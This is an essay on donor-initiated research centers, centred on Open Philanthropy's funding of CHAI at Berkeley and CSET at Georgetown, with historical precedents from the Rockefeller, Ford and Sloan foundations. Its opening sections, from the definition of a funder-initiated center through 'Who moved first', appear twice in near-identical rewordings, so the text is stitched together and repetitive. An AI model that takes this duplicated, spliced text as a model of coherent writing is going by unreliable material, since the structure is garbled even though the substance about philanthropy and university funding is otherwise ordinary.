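# Funder-initiated AI safety and AI governance centers: CHAI, CSET and their precedents

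## What a funder-initiated research center is

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, that studies how to build AI that reliably benefits people. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks, founded it in 2016. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank within Georgetown University's School of Foreign Service, in Washington. Jason Matheny, a former head of the US intelligence community's research agency, founded it in 2019 to give policymakers analysis of how new technologies, particularly AI, affect security. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy supported both launches, with $5.6 million for CHAI and $55 million for CSET.

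CHAI and CSET are both funder-initiated centers, meaning research centers that a donor helped create by seeking a leader or shaping the plan before any organization existed. The size of the gift matters little, so a $50 million donation to a laboratory that has run for thirty years would not make it funder-initiated.

The label comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder and former chief executive of Open Philanthropy. In *Funder-Initiated Startups* (2015), he said he was somewhat surprised by how often a funder had taken the lead in creating a major nonprofit. One would expect the people who work on an idea full time to found the organization, and he could think of few companies whose concept and first recruits came from investors. His explanations, which he offered as speculation, mostly concern money. Donors want very different things, whereas investors all want returns, so a person with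 an idea for a nonprofit may not write it up until a likely donor appears. A young nonprofit usually can't support itself through its first customers while it proves itself, as a young company can. Someone who leaves a secure job to start a nonprofit also takes a financial risk without the prospect of getting rich. Even so, Karnofsky thought donors should treat creating an organization as "something of a last resort", because it takes far more work than supporting an existing one.

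In the mid-2010s, there was not much in AI safety or AI governance for donors to support. AI safety is technical research into making AI systems do what people intend and keeping them from doing serious harm. AI governance is the work of devising and studying the laws, standards and institutions that guide how people build and use AI. Several early donors took up the subject because they feared that advanced AI might pose an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Open Philanthropy started giving in this area in 2015. Alexander Berger and Emily Oehlsen recall in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that few philanthropists had taken it up by then and nobody could say with much confidence which policies would help. They say this uncertainty is why the organization funded academic research, new institutions and the training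 of people.

### Who moved first

Sometimes a center begins when a large donor sees that a field lacks something and looks for a person to build it. Karnofsky (2015) argued in *Key Questions about Philanthropy, Part 1* that donors are well placed to do this because they know all the organizations working on a cause and have the funds to add one. A Gates Foundation official told Karnofsky's team that a program officer at another foundation had largely recruited the staff of an anti-tobacco group.

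In other cases the donor and the leader work out the plan together, which is roughly how CHAI began. According to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*, the grantmaker had talked with Russell several times about supporting his work, and after making AI risk a priority for 2016 it began discussing a new center at Berkeley in more concrete terms.

In other cases, the leader brings a finished proposal and the donor decides whether to fund it. Karnofsky (2013), in *Challenges of Passive Funding*, called this passive funding and distinguished it from active funding, in which the donor helps make the strategy and then finds partners to carry it out. A donor who funds a finished proposal has not designed the center, so under a strict definition the center is not funder-initiated.

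In practice, the initiative often comes from both the funder and the grantee. Every project proposal that Karnofsky had seen from a large organization was written for a specific funder, and staff usually developed the detailed write-ups together with that funder. He also describes a professor who had long wanted to propose a group to study how scientists do research, but had never written the proposal because no funder seemed likely to care. After reading a post on the subject by Karnofsky's team, the professor asked whether they would like to see a proposal. The idea was the professor's, but it would probably not have been proposed without the donor's blog.

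CSET is hard to classify for a similar reason. In *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, Open Philanthropy describes a lack of good advice to policymakers about AI, a gap it badly wanted to see filled, and credits Matheny with assembling the founding team. That account is consistent with a donor looking for a leader, but also with two parties planning together.

Both of these accounts come from the donor. Staff at Berkeley and at CSET reviewed them before publication, which gives some protection against factual errors but not much against flattering emphasis. Based on the incentives, I would guess that the bias could run in either direction. A grantmaker may like to take credit for a center it admires, but a think tank looks less independent if its donor designed it, so everyone involved also has a reason to play down the donor's role. Helen Toner, who worked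 at Open Philanthropy before she helped to found CSET and who now directs it, focuses on the staff when she tells the story in CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). She writes that "We saw an opportunity", and her letter doesn't mention that a donor had also seen one.

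## What a funder-initiated research center is

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, that studies how to build artificial intelligence that reliably benefits people. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks, founded it in 2016. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank in Washington, within Georgetown University's School of Foreign Service. Jason Matheny, a former head of the US intelligence community's research agency, founded it in 2019 to advise policymakers on the security implications of new technologies, particularly AI. Open Philanthropy funded both launches, with $5.6 million for CHAI and $55 million for CSET.

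CHAI and CSET are both funder-initiated centers, which are research centers that a donor helped create by seeking a leader or shaping the plan before any organization existed. The size of the donation matters little, so a $50 million gift to a laboratory that has run for thirty years does not make it funder-initiated.

The label comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder and former chief executive of Open Philanthropy. In *Funder-Initiated Startups* (2015), he wrote that he was somewhat surprised by how often a funder had taken the lead in creating a major nonprofit. One would expect the people who work on an idea full time to found the organization, and Karnofsky could think of few companies whose concept and first recruits came from the investors. He speculated about the reasons, which mostly concern money. Investors all want returns, but donors want very different things, so a person with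 an idea may not bother to write it up until a likely donor appears. A young nonprofit, unlike a young company, usually can't support itself with revenue from its first customers while it proves itself. Someone who starts a nonprofit without a solid source of funds also takes a financial risk without the prospect of getting rich. Even so, Karnofsky thought donors should treat creating an organization as "something of a last resort", because it takes far more work than supporting an existing one.

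AI safety is technical research into making AI systems do what people intend and keeping them from doing serious harm. AI governance is the design and study of laws, standards and institutions that steer how people build and use AI. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, and some researchers and donors fear that advanced AI poses one. Open Philanthropy started giving in this area in 2015. Alexander Berger and Emily Oehlsen write in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that few philanthropists had taken it up by then and there were not many obvious things to do. They say the organization funded academic research, new institutions and the training of people because of that uncertainty.

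### Who moved first

Some centers with a large founding donor begin when the donor sees that a field lacks something and looks for a person to build it. Karnofsky (2015), in *Key Questions about Philanthropy, Part 1*, argued that donors may be well placed to do this, since they know the organizations working on a cause and have the funds to add one. A Gates Foundation official told Karnofsky's team about an anti-tobacco group whose staff had been largely recruited by a program officer at another foundation.

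In other cases, the donor and the leader work out the plan together. CHAI began more or less this way. According to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*, the grantmaker had talked with Russell several times about supporting his work, and it began to discuss a new center at Berkeley in more concrete terms after making AI risk a priority for 2016.

In other cases, the leader brings a finished proposal, and the donor accepts or rejects it. Karnofsky (2013), in *Challenges of Passive Funding*, called this passive funding and distinguished it from active funding, in which the donor helps develop the strategy and then finds partners to carry it out. A center that starts from a finished proposal gets its money from the donor but not its design, so strictly speaking it is not funder-initiated.

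Real cases are often mixed. Every project proposal Karnofsky had seen from a large organization was written for a specific funder, and the organization usually developed the detailed write-up with that funder. Karnofsky also describes a professor who had long wanted to propose a group devoted to meta-research, the study of how research works, but had never written the proposal because no funder seemed likely to care. After reading a post on the subject by Karnofsky's team, the professor asked whether they would like to see a proposal. The professor already had the idea but might never have proposed it without the donor's post.

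CSET is hard to place for a similar reason. In *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, Open Philanthropy describes a lack of good advice to policymakers about AI, a gap it badly wanted to see filled, and credits Matheny with assembling the founding team. That account is equally consistent with a donor looking for a leader and with two parties planning together.

Both of these accounts come from the donor. Staff at Berkeley and CSET reviewed them before publication, which gives some protection against factual errors but little against flattering emphasis. A grantmaker may like to take credit for a center it admires, but everyone involved also has a reason to play down the donor's part, because a think tank looks less independent if its donor designed it. Helen Toner, who worked at Open Philanthropy before she helped to found CSET and who now directs it, tells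 the story as one about the staff in her letter in CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). She writes, "We saw an opportunity", and does not mention the founding donor.

### The donor, the university and the money

According to GiveWell (2017), Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. It became independent in June 2017. Karnofsky recalls that GiveWell had the idea for the project only after Good Ventures showed a strong interest in its work, so Open Philanthropy was itself something of a funder-initiated startup. In *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with Stanford PACS, the university's philanthropy center, Tuna explains that Good Ventures has no staff, though she and Moskovitz have given away more than $5 billion through it. Open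 Philanthropy's staff investigated and recommended grants, and Good Ventures paid for most of them.

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. For most of its history it had worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures" (Coefficient Giving, *The Story Behind Our New Name*, 2025), and it wanted a name that suited an adviser to many donors. Good Ventures remains its partner, but money from other donors came to more than $100 million in 2024 and over twice that by November 2025, according to a Coefficient Giving press release (2025).

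Good Ventures cannot pay CHAI or CSET directly, because each is part of a university and has no legal identity of its own. Good Ventures' *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, the foundation's record of the first CSET grant, lists Georgetown as the recipient and the center only as the purpose. The host university employs the staff, holds the money and sets the rules. The director leads the research, and usually the fundraising, but does not sign for the money. The University of California's *Classification of Gifts and Sponsored Awards* (2022) allows only authorized officials to sign. Under Harvard University's *Gift vs. Sponsored Award Policy* (2011), even a gift for one professor's work formally goes to the President and Fellows of Harvard College. A freestanding institute has its own legal identity and board, so it can sign for itself.

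What the donor may demand afterwards depends on whether the university treats the money as a gift or as a sponsored grant, usually called a sponsored award. With a gift, the donor gives up control and gets nothing substantial in return. The donor may name the field or center the money is for and ask for a general report, but the university decides how to spend it. According to Harvard, unspent gift money does not go back to the donor or follow a professor who moves elsewhere. A sponsored award pays for a particular piece of work and comes with a plan, a budget, an end date and regular reports. Leftover money typically returns to the sponsor, who can often reclaim some of the rest if the work is not done.

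Distinguishing a gift from a sponsored award takes judgment. The University of California treats funding as a sponsored award if it comes from the US federal government, involves testing the funder's proprietary materials, or carries any term that gives the funder intellectual property rights or control over how the university releases its results. Even a requirement to publish the results as open source counts as control. Otherwise, officials weigh smaller signs. A broad research focus suggests a gift, while a clause requiring the funder's approval for changes of key personnel suggests a sponsored award. Private foundations call almost everything they give a "grant", so a university can classify a founding grant as a gift. Russell (2023), in *Progress Report*, describes CHAI's support as "gifts from independent donors", and CSET's *Funding Policy* also refers to gifts, but the wording a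 center uses to thank funders is weak evidence of how accountants classified each payment.

Donors also choose between general support, which a center may spend on its whole program, and support for one named project. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records a general support grant of $275,000 for CSET in October 2024, for twelve months. The money is restricted to the center, so CSET can move it from chips to biotechnology but Georgetown cannot move it to the law school.

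Indirect costs are what a university takes from a grant for buildings and administration, which are hard to assign to a single project. Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* caps them for universities at 10 percent of direct costs. Under the present cap, a $55 million grant, the size of CSET's first, could include at most $5 million in indirect costs on top of $50 million in direct costs. Harvard FAS's *Indirect Costs* explains that when a funder doesn't pay the full overhead, the university's Faculty of Arts and Sciences pays the difference with money it would have used for something else. A host university may therefore be subsidizing a center that its donor appears to fund entirely.

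All of this money runs out except an endowment, which the university invests and keeps while the center spends a yearly payout of a few percent. An endowment can fund a center permanently, but it has to be large. Russell thought CHAI might eventually spend about $7 million a year, which would require a $175 million endowment at a 4 percent payout, about thirty times the founding grant.

### What to ask of such a center

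A donor has little legal control over a gift once it is made, but can still decide whether to make another. That is why the first thing to find out about a center is who sets its agenda. CSET's stated policy is to take its topics from policymakers' questions and from gaps its staff notice. That may well be true from week to week, but Karnofsky thought that funders have much of their effect earlier, when they choose a cause, and that it is often proper for a donor to make support conditional on the grantee putting that cause first. Open Philanthropy wrote that Matheny "broadly shares our interest" in doing good cost-effectively. A donor who has chosen the subject and found a like-minded leader might never need to ask the center for anything.

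It is harder to observe whether a center can disagree with its donor, because there is no record of the papers that researchers were afraid to write. Karnofsky suspected that many organizations want money badly enough to act against their own interests when an opinionated funder pushes them. The relationship can be lopsided, as at CSET, where Open Philanthropy is the only donor listed at $10 million or more. Berger and Oehlsen reply, in effect, that Open Philanthropy has funded many people who disagree about the risks of AI, and that it once gave the top prize in an essay contest to a paper that strongly challenged its own views. This is some evidence that it tolerates disagreement, but the prize was a one-off, and a center with forty salaries to pay has more to lose by disagreeing than an essay contestant does.

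Two other questions are what the center changes, whether among students and other researchers or in laws and official decisions, and what survives when the founding donor or director leaves. Open Philanthropy considered the second question from the start when funding CSET, writing of Matheny, "Were he to depart, we would need to reconsider our support".

A center may do well on every count for reasons other than the donor's initiative. Donors pick people who are already doing well. Open Philanthropy backed Russell because it knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic more focused on the risks of advanced AI, and he already had about $2.1 million from three other sources, most of it committed. CHAI's researchers would presumably have written some of their later work anyway. An AI center that opened before the boom of the 2020s was also going to find a growing audience, whoever funded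 it. And the known examples are mostly survivors. Karnofsky looked up ten major American think tanks and found that a funder seemed to have played a large part in starting five of them, but a sample of famous think tanks can't be used to estimate how many donor-started ones closed within a few years.

The donor's money and the donor's initiative are separate causes. If Russell had written the whole plan alone and sent it to Open Philanthropy, the same $5.6 million might have opened much the same center. There is some direct evidence that the money mattered. Open Philanthropy understood that Russell would not announce a center of this kind without substantial new funds, and it knew of no other donor likely to provide them soon. But Russell had also applied to the National Science Foundation for roughly $7 million to $10 million over ten years, in a very competitive program. Open Philanthropy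 chose not to wait for the result, which it did not expect until well into 2017. CHAI probably would not have opened in 2016 without Open Philanthropy's money, but if the federal bid had succeeded, Berkeley might still have had a center a year or so later, funded by a sponsored award instead of a philanthropist's gift.

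## How the Rockefeller, Ford and Sloan foundations built centers and fields, 1913 to the 1980s

Russell could apply to the National Science Foundation, but American scientists had no such agency before the Second World War. Robert Kohler, in *The Management of Science* (1976), calls the large private foundations of that period the most significant patrons of academic science in the country. Government and industry spent more, but on research they designed and ran themselves. A foundation that wanted a new kind of school or a new field could often get one because few others were paying for academic science.

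The Rockefeller Foundation, founded in 1913 with an oil fortune, was the first to build centers and fields on a large scale. The Ford and Sloan foundations, both funded with money from the car industry, began doing the same after 1945.

### Welch and the Johns Hopkins school

Officials of the new Rockefeller Foundation believed that public health should be a separate profession allied to medicine. Two men wrote the plan for a school in 1915: William Henry Welch, a pathologist who had helped found the Johns Hopkins medical school, and Wickliffe Rose, who had run a Rockefeller campaign against hookworm. Welch wanted an institute for scientific research, while Rose wanted to train people for practical work. In June 1916 the foundation's executive committee approved an institute at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore. Its name, the School of Hygiene and Public Health, was a compromise between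 the two views. The university received $267,000 that year and Welch became the first director, according to the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health's *Our First Century*.

So Welch, one of the two people who designed the school, also got to run it at his own university. The foundation openly backed Welch himself. Abraham Flexner, whose survey of medical schools had made him the most influential critic of American medical education, had said that if he had a million dollars to give he would "give it to Dr. Welch", as Hektoen International recounts. *Medicine*, a short profile of Welch in Time, quotes the foundation's 1920 judgment, made when Welch was 70, that ten more years of his work were "more important, in our estimation, than the advantages offered by other universities". According to Time, his reputation brought the school $7 million.

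Public health may not have needed separate schools. Milton Rosenau was already directing a school for health officers that Harvard ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and he published an article on public health education two months before Welch and Rose finished their plan. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *The birth of public health education* (2015) treats that article as a founding document of the field, though Harvard has an interest in the claim. *Schools of Public Health*, a critical history, objects that Flexner and Rose, neither of them a physician, swung the decision toward separate schools and away from departments of preventive medicine inside medical schools. Nobody can say how well those departments would have done. In 1938 Alan Gregg, the Rockefeller Foundation's own director of medical sciences, still described supporting them as a "hitherto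 untried process" (quoted in Litsios, *On the "hitherto untried process of giving doctors adequate training"*, 2010).

The foundation then sponsored schools on the Hopkins model in the United States and abroad through the 1920s and 1930s. The original school continued after its founding director stepped down in 1926, and it is now named after a later donor, Michael Bloomberg.

### Warren Weaver's program

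The Johns Hopkins school was a single institution with a single leader. Warren Weaver's program, which began in 1933, funded projects in existing laboratories instead of opening a center. As a foundation officer, Weaver tried to change the direction of a whole science by choosing which projects to fund.

This was a break with Rockefeller practice. Through the 1920s the family's several boards gave universities money for buildings and endowment and left the choice of research to them. The General Education Board put $12.2 million into the natural sciences in the United States and set aside only 1.1 percent of it for research. Kohler attributes this restraint partly to the trustees, conservative men of affairs who feared being accused of dictating the course of science. But by the middle of the decade the universities had grown so much that capital grants no longer made a great difference to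 them, and a foundation with a fixed endowment had to concentrate on something narrower to have much effect. In 1928 Raymond Fosdick, Rockefeller's chief counsel, merged the boards into one foundation whose officers would support research directly.

Chance had a good deal to do with what they supported. After a series of acting directors, Herman Spoehr took over the natural sciences division in September 1930. He was a plant physiologist who wanted to build up the basic science behind agriculture and forestry, but he resigned in August 1931. Max Mason, the foundation's president and a mathematical physicist, then looked for a physical scientist and chose Weaver, a former colleague from the University of Wisconsin. Weaver had no training in biology, but he believed that the future of physical science lay in applying it to living things. Kohler remarks that this was what Mason and the trustees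 wanted to hear.

Weaver's first proposal covered nearly all of natural science. Mason cut most of it, and the trustees dropped earth science a year or so later, which left the physics and chemistry of what Weaver called "vital processes". Weaver mainly used project grants, which averaged about $6,700 a year and usually lasted three years. Each paid for a planned piece of work, which often brought physical scientists and biologists together. This let Weaver pick projects that fitted his program, and Kohler says he could often discreetly influence them. By the end of 1934 he had chosen 39 projects. One grant paid for biological work with heavy water at Columbia University. Another helped Theodor Svedberg in Sweden adapt the ultracentrifuge, a machine that spins molecules apart, for use in biochemistry.

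Weaver described the program to the trustees in much grander terms, asking in a 1934 report whether science could bring sex under rational control and learn to breed "superior men". Some trustees were unconvinced, and Fosdick led a review that year in which several outside scientists objected to the idea of planned research. Simon Flexner, Abraham's brother and the head of the Rockefeller Institute, warned that the officers, "captivated by their own notions", might have imposed their ideas on laboratories, and that a plan would tempt scientists into fields for the sake of the grants. Fosdick partly agreed, writing that if a foundation announces an interest in anthropology or astronomy, there will be "plenty of institutions that will develop a zeal" for it.

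Fosdick nevertheless sided with the officers, and the review left them with more power. To save money, the trustees abolished the grants that universities could spend as they liked and told officers to wind down older programs outside the chosen fields. The Depression also forced Weaver to give up side interests that would probably have diluted the program.

Weaver named the field "molecular biology" in the foundation's 1938 annual report. The program ran until 1951, when he presented the plan for leaving it. The Rockefeller Archive Center describes an orderly handover, in which the foundation moved on to agriculture after government and industry had begun to fund the field on a larger scale. But according to CSPO's *Science Spawned by Foundations*, federal money displaced the foundation's against Weaver's advice. The historian of science Pnina Abir-Am argues in *The Rockefeller Foundation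 and the Post-WW2 Transnational Ecology of Science Policy* (2010) that the foundation failed to adapt to the postwar world and eventually opted out of science policy altogether.

The foundation gave some grantees longer-term support. In January 1954 it offered the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) $1.5 million for chemical biology if Caltech raised the same amount within three years. Engineering and Science's *Chemical Biology* (1954) described the arrangement as a welcome way to put the work on a long-term basis.

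### How much the money changed

Molecular biology is the example that admirers of ambitious philanthropy cite most readily. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller Foundation Establishes Molecular Biology* credits the foundation with establishing the field "almost singlehandedly". *A report on scientific branch creation*, recently posted on an online forum, states that 15 of 18 Nobel laureates in the field had received Rockefeller money.

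Kohler's own claim is more modest. He thinks Weaver's idea was not new, since reformers in genetics and embryology were already calling for more chemistry and physics, and he attributes the choice of field to historical contingency. Weaver did invent a job, the "manager of science", who surveys a field from outside, decides where it is weak and looks for people to strengthen it. Kohler thinks this had real effects, above all on biochemistry. Weaver passed over most of the discipline's established leaders in favor of chemists, physicists and physiologists, and by the late 1930s a new generation of biochemists, many of them from his program, knew how to use isotopes and the ultracentrifuge.

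Abir-Am attacked the standard account in 1982, and four other historians wrote replies. *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología* (García Deister, 2011) describes the dispute. Abir-Am accepts that the foundation was one of the steadiest funders of this kind of biology from the 1930s on, but argues that this does not show it produced the discipline that emerged around 1960. The foundation's policy was to move instruments and techniques from physics into biology, which she calls a colonization of one science by another. She considers its contribution to the new discipline more apparent than real.

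In *The Molecular Revolution in Biology* (1990), Robert Olby, who wrote one of the replies, separates the broad molecular biology of the 1930s, which was about instruments and large molecules, from the narrower and more famous science that followed the discovery of DNA's structure in 1953. Most researchers in the earlier period thought that genes were made of protein. Weaver was therefore funding the study of the wrong molecule for understanding heredity, although William Astbury, one of his favorite grantees, ran the laboratory that took the first X-ray photographs of nucleic acids. Olby is not persuaded that this instrument-led work lacked biological thinking.

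Kohler and Abir-Am largely measure different things. Kohler asks whether scientists did different work because of the grants, while Abir-Am asks whether the grants created a discipline. The evidence that the grants changed scientists' work is fairly good. Linus Pauling, for example, was a structural chemist at Caltech when Weaver's program began. In January 1935 he thanked Weaver for a three-year commitment and reported that he had already begun experiments on hemoglobin (Pauling 1935, *Letter from Linus Pauling to Warren Weaver*). Weaver admitted in 1936 that much of his money had only added to the quantity of research, and he named Pauling among the few whose work it had redirected. The count of Nobel laureates is much weaker evidence, because Weaver sought out the ablest people in several sciences, and such people win prizes whoever funds them.

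### Ford and the behavioral sciences

The Ford Foundation became a national force only around 1950, when it was suddenly the richest foundation in America. In 1948 it had already helped RAND, a research organization that began in 1946 as a project of the Army Air Forces, become an independent nonprofit. Ford backed RAND with credit, which made the separation affordable. H. Rowan Gaither, the lawyer who arranged the deal, went on to direct the study that set Ford's own program. Decades later, RAND again turned to a foundation, this time for work on AI.

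That program had five aims, including world peace and what The Harvard Crimson's *Ford Foundation Gives $300,000* (1950) called "a fundamental study of human conduct". Harvard and six other universities each got about $300,000 for research on behavior before the foundation had a division to oversee it. Gaither then hired Bernard Berelson, former head of the library school at the University of Chicago, to run such a division. Berelson wanted social research that relied on observation and measurement, and he popularized the term "behavioral science" for it.

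The idea of a center came from outside the Ford Foundation. In an oral history at Columbia University, Frank Stanton, the president of the broadcaster CBS and a psychologist by training, recalled that he and the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld had been interested in a place where disciplines could exchange ideas. Berelson had caught "the same virus" and helped turn the idea into a formal proposal to Ford, his employer, so the foundation was not a passive funder. Ford gave $3.5 million, and The Harvard Crimson's *Buck and Sears Directing Behavioral Study* reported in February 1953 that the new Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences had a board of educators and businessmen. Ralph Tyler, an educational researcher from Berelson's old university, became its director.

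The Center opened in 1954 near Stanford University. It has no permanent faculty, and fellows come for a year to work on whatever they like. That left Ford with little say over what they wrote, though the selection of fellows still mattered.

Ford had much more influence through its other grants to universities. *Ford Foundation and Social Control*, a critical account from the left by Science for the People, puts them at more than $23 million between 1951 and 1957, more than any other institution invested, including the federal government. Emily Hauptmann, a political scientist, has used archival records to study the money's effect on her discipline. Her 2012 paper, *The Ford Foundation and the rise of behavioralism in political science*, argues that Ford shaped the behavioral approach and helped establish it when few political scientists supported it. *The Constitution of Behavioralism*,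 her longer treatment, stresses that the foundation's staff committed early and openly to steering the social sciences in that direction. This is better evidence of influence than anyone has for Weaver, because the approach had so few supporters in the discipline beforehand.

The division closed in 1957 and Berelson went back to Chicago. The Center survived, though not comfortably. The Online Archive of California's *Guide to the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences Records* lists "continuation plans" that Tyler was drawing up from 1959, five years after the opening. The Center remained a freestanding institute until 2008, when it became part of Stanford. Much later, CASBS announced that Ford, its founding donor and by then one of several supporters, had given it a one-year grant of $450,000 for core support and provisionally promised two more years of funding.

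### Arms control inside universities

In the 1970s the Ford Foundation paid for a set of university centers on arms control, the closest precedent for CSET. McGeorge Bundy, the foundation's president from 1966 to 1979, had been a Harvard dean and then national security adviser to President Kennedy. He and Paul Doty, a Harvard chemist who had advised the government on disarmament, worried that nobody was training successors to the scientists who understood nuclear weapons and how to limit them, most of whom had learned during the Second World War.

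According to local lore, the two men worked out a remedy over a pitcher of martinis at a summer meeting in Aspen, Colorado, and sketched it on a napkin. Steven Miller, who has long worked at the Harvard center and collected the story, says only that it might be true. Records show that Ford's board set aside $4.5 million in March 1973, after a report from consultants whom Bundy had convened. The foundation approached a few universities on its own initiative, and Bundy, who made the program a personal priority, bypassed the usual procedures. Harvard received $3 million, with Doty in charge, and Cornell received $400,000 over five years. MIT, Stanford and an institute in Geneva also got grants.

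Ford already knew Doty. Since 1963 it had paid for the Soviet-American disarmament talks that he chaired, according to a historical note in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *RG XXI-B*. Stanford also relied on close ties with foundations. *Making the Peaks Higher* (2024) finds that the university won its large foundation grants between 1910 and 1960 mainly through dealings among a small group of individuals. Bundy stayed close to the subject as well as to the people. In 1978, while still president of Ford, he told Harvard's arms-control seminar in a talk that the balance of terror was "very sturdy indeed", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Bundy Discusses Nuclear Weapons*.

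Ford's grant to Cornell's Peace Studies Program suggests that the foundation did not fund only people who agreed with it. The chemist Franklin Long had founded the program in 1970, and Ford's money enlarged it. Its first project, published in 1972, was a study of the harm that American bombing was doing to civilians in Indochina. Bundy had been one of the architects of the American war in Vietnam, but his foundation gave Cornell the money the next year. Ford's choice of subject did constrain the field, though. It paid for work on arms control, which meant managing the competition with the Soviet Union, so people who wanted outright disarmament, or no treaties at all, had less to gain. Stanford University's *Third Interim Report to the Ford Foundation* opened by acknowledging the "many, disparate views" on the purpose of arms control.

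The program did well at training people. Harvard supported 11 fellows in its first year and more than 400 over the next quarter century. Ashton Carter, who later directed Harvard's center, and William Perry, who co-directed Stanford's, both became secretary of defense. Cornell produced no comparable officials and was better known for critics of the arms race. Some of the difference must come from the universities themselves, since people who wanted to lead the Defense Department were always more likely to be at Harvard.

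Ford planned its departure more carefully than Rockefeller had. In 1977 it gave Harvard $4 million to turn the annual grants into a permanent endowment and the program into a center at the Kennedy School of Government, the first of six planned there, according to The Harvard Crimson's *$4 Million Granted to Kennedy School*. *A $4 Million Vote of Confidence* quotes Ira Jackson, an associate dean, as saying the endowment would spare the program "job shop" contract studies for the government and dependence on soft annual grants. Harvard's center still had an income when the Cold War ended and most large foundations lost interest in security. The Belfer family endowed it again in 1997, and it took their name.

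Cornell's deal was smaller and went worse. In 1978 Ford offered $500,000 toward an endowment if the university added $250,000 and promised the program another $30,000 a year, rising over time. A $750,000 endowment yields $30,000 a year at a 4 percent payout, so the promise was worth roughly as much as the endowment. Cornell never kept that promise, though it gave the program some office space and administrative help. In 1983 a Cornell vice president noted in a memo that the university had also failed to look for the extra endowment its president had promised Bundy. By then Ford had no further grant to withhold. The program survived, partly because the MacArthur Foundation supported it for some 25 years.

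### Sloan and cognitive science

Ford's behavioral funding reached the study of computers and thought early, through a grant that the Social Science Research Council (SSRC) used to set up a committee on simulating human thinking with computers. SSRC's *Simulation of Cognitive Processes* describes a training institute on the subject that the council ran at RAND in the summer of 1958. By then, psychologists, linguists and computer scientists were often talking to each other. *Cognitive science*, an overview of the field, says many commentators date its conception to one day of a symposium at MIT in September 1956. Harvard had a Center for Cognitive Studies by 1960.

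When the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation began funding cognitive science, the field was about twenty years old and had no departments. George Miller, one of the psychologists at the 1956 symposium, later recalled that two Sloan vice presidents, Stephen White and Arthur Singer, had just finished a program in neuroscience and thought the obvious next step was to connect the brain with the mind. Sloan called the new program cognitive science. *What was/is "Cognitive Science" (CS)?* traces the name to the early 1960s, but Sloan gave people in half a dozen departments a reason to use it. From the late 1970s into the 1980s, the foundation spent an amount usually estimated at $15 million to $20 million, mostly on grants to a limited number of universities, including MIT and the University of California's campuses at Berkeley and San Diego. The program had no single leader like Welch or Doty, so Sloan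 relied on committees, and each university chose its own people.

This made it harder to say what the field was. In 1978 a committee of scholars wrote a state-of-the-art report for Sloan. It drew six disciplines (psychology, linguistics, computer science, philosophy, anthropology and neuroscience) as the corners of a hexagon, with lines for the links that already existed. The committee wrote that the disciplines shared the aim of discovering how the mind represents and computes, and how the brain does it. Howard Gardner, whose history of the field appeared in 1985, recounts that readers took strong exception to the report and that it was never formally published. The dispute is understandable, because a definition based on computation suits computer scientists far better than anthropologists, and the readers all knew that a foundation with millions of dollars to distribute had asked for the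 report.

Sloan's funding for cognitive science ran out in the late 1980s, but by then other funders were interested. Pennisi's *Two Foundations Collaborate On Cognitive Neuroscience* reports that around 1990 the McDonnell and Pew foundations put $12 million into cognitive neuroscience, a neighboring field, and that more than a dozen universities competed for six grants of $1.2 million. The National Science Foundation was planning its own initiative, and in 1993 it held a workshop on undergraduate teaching. Participants surveyed a sample of the existing programs, according to Stillings (1993), *Undergraduate Education in Cognitive Science*. The research programs listed in the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation's *2004 Annual Report* (2004) include theoretical neurobiology and a census of marine life, but not cognitive science.

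A journal, a society, several degree programs and a department at San Diego remained, but it is doubtful that they amount to a discipline. In 2019 Rafael Núñez and colleagues examined who published in the journal, whom they cited and what the degree programs taught. They concluded that the six disciplines had never merged and that psychology had largely taken over. Sloan's officers had wanted to bridge a gap between fields. They got many people to work on either side of it and left some lasting institutions, a partial success that is perhaps more typical than the success of molecular biology.

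### Programs that ended early

Welch's school and molecular biology lasted, as did the famous think tanks that Karnofsky looked up, but the Rockefeller archives also record many programs that did not. Before Weaver arrived, an officer, Edwin Embree, had started a human biology program that included a large grant for work on "racial hybrids". The foundation ended the program in its 1928 reorganization. Its earth science program lasted about a year. In 1938 Weaver called biophysics "an orphan subject" whose young researchers had little chance of a permanent job, and the foundation declined to pay for the chairs and laboratories that might have changed that.

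Rockefeller money went to anthropology partly because of the Galton Society, a group of eugenicists who hoped to promote the study of race. It instead paid for fieldwork in Australia and the Pacific that helped make cultural relativism the discipline's common theme. The funding completely failed to achieve what the eugenicists wanted, though it was well spent by most other standards. Jones-Kern (2008) finds that anthropology and archaeology together received only $2.2 million of the nearly $55 million that two Rockefeller philanthropies spent on the social sciences between 1918 and 1940, and that the Rockefeller Foundation had stopped funding both fields by the end of that period.

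Even a full list of attempts would not give a clear success rate, because it is unclear what counts as one attempt. Weaver's program could count as one success, as 39 early projects of which only a few changed anything, or as one field that flourished among several that the foundation dropped. The missing failures also affect the lessons that donors, including the grantmaker that paid for the case studies collected in Open Philanthropy's *History of Philanthropy*, draw from these stories. Mason had worked with Weaver, and Bundy had known Doty for years, but these cases don't show that donors do best when they back people they know, because the officers behind the forgotten programs presumably did the same.

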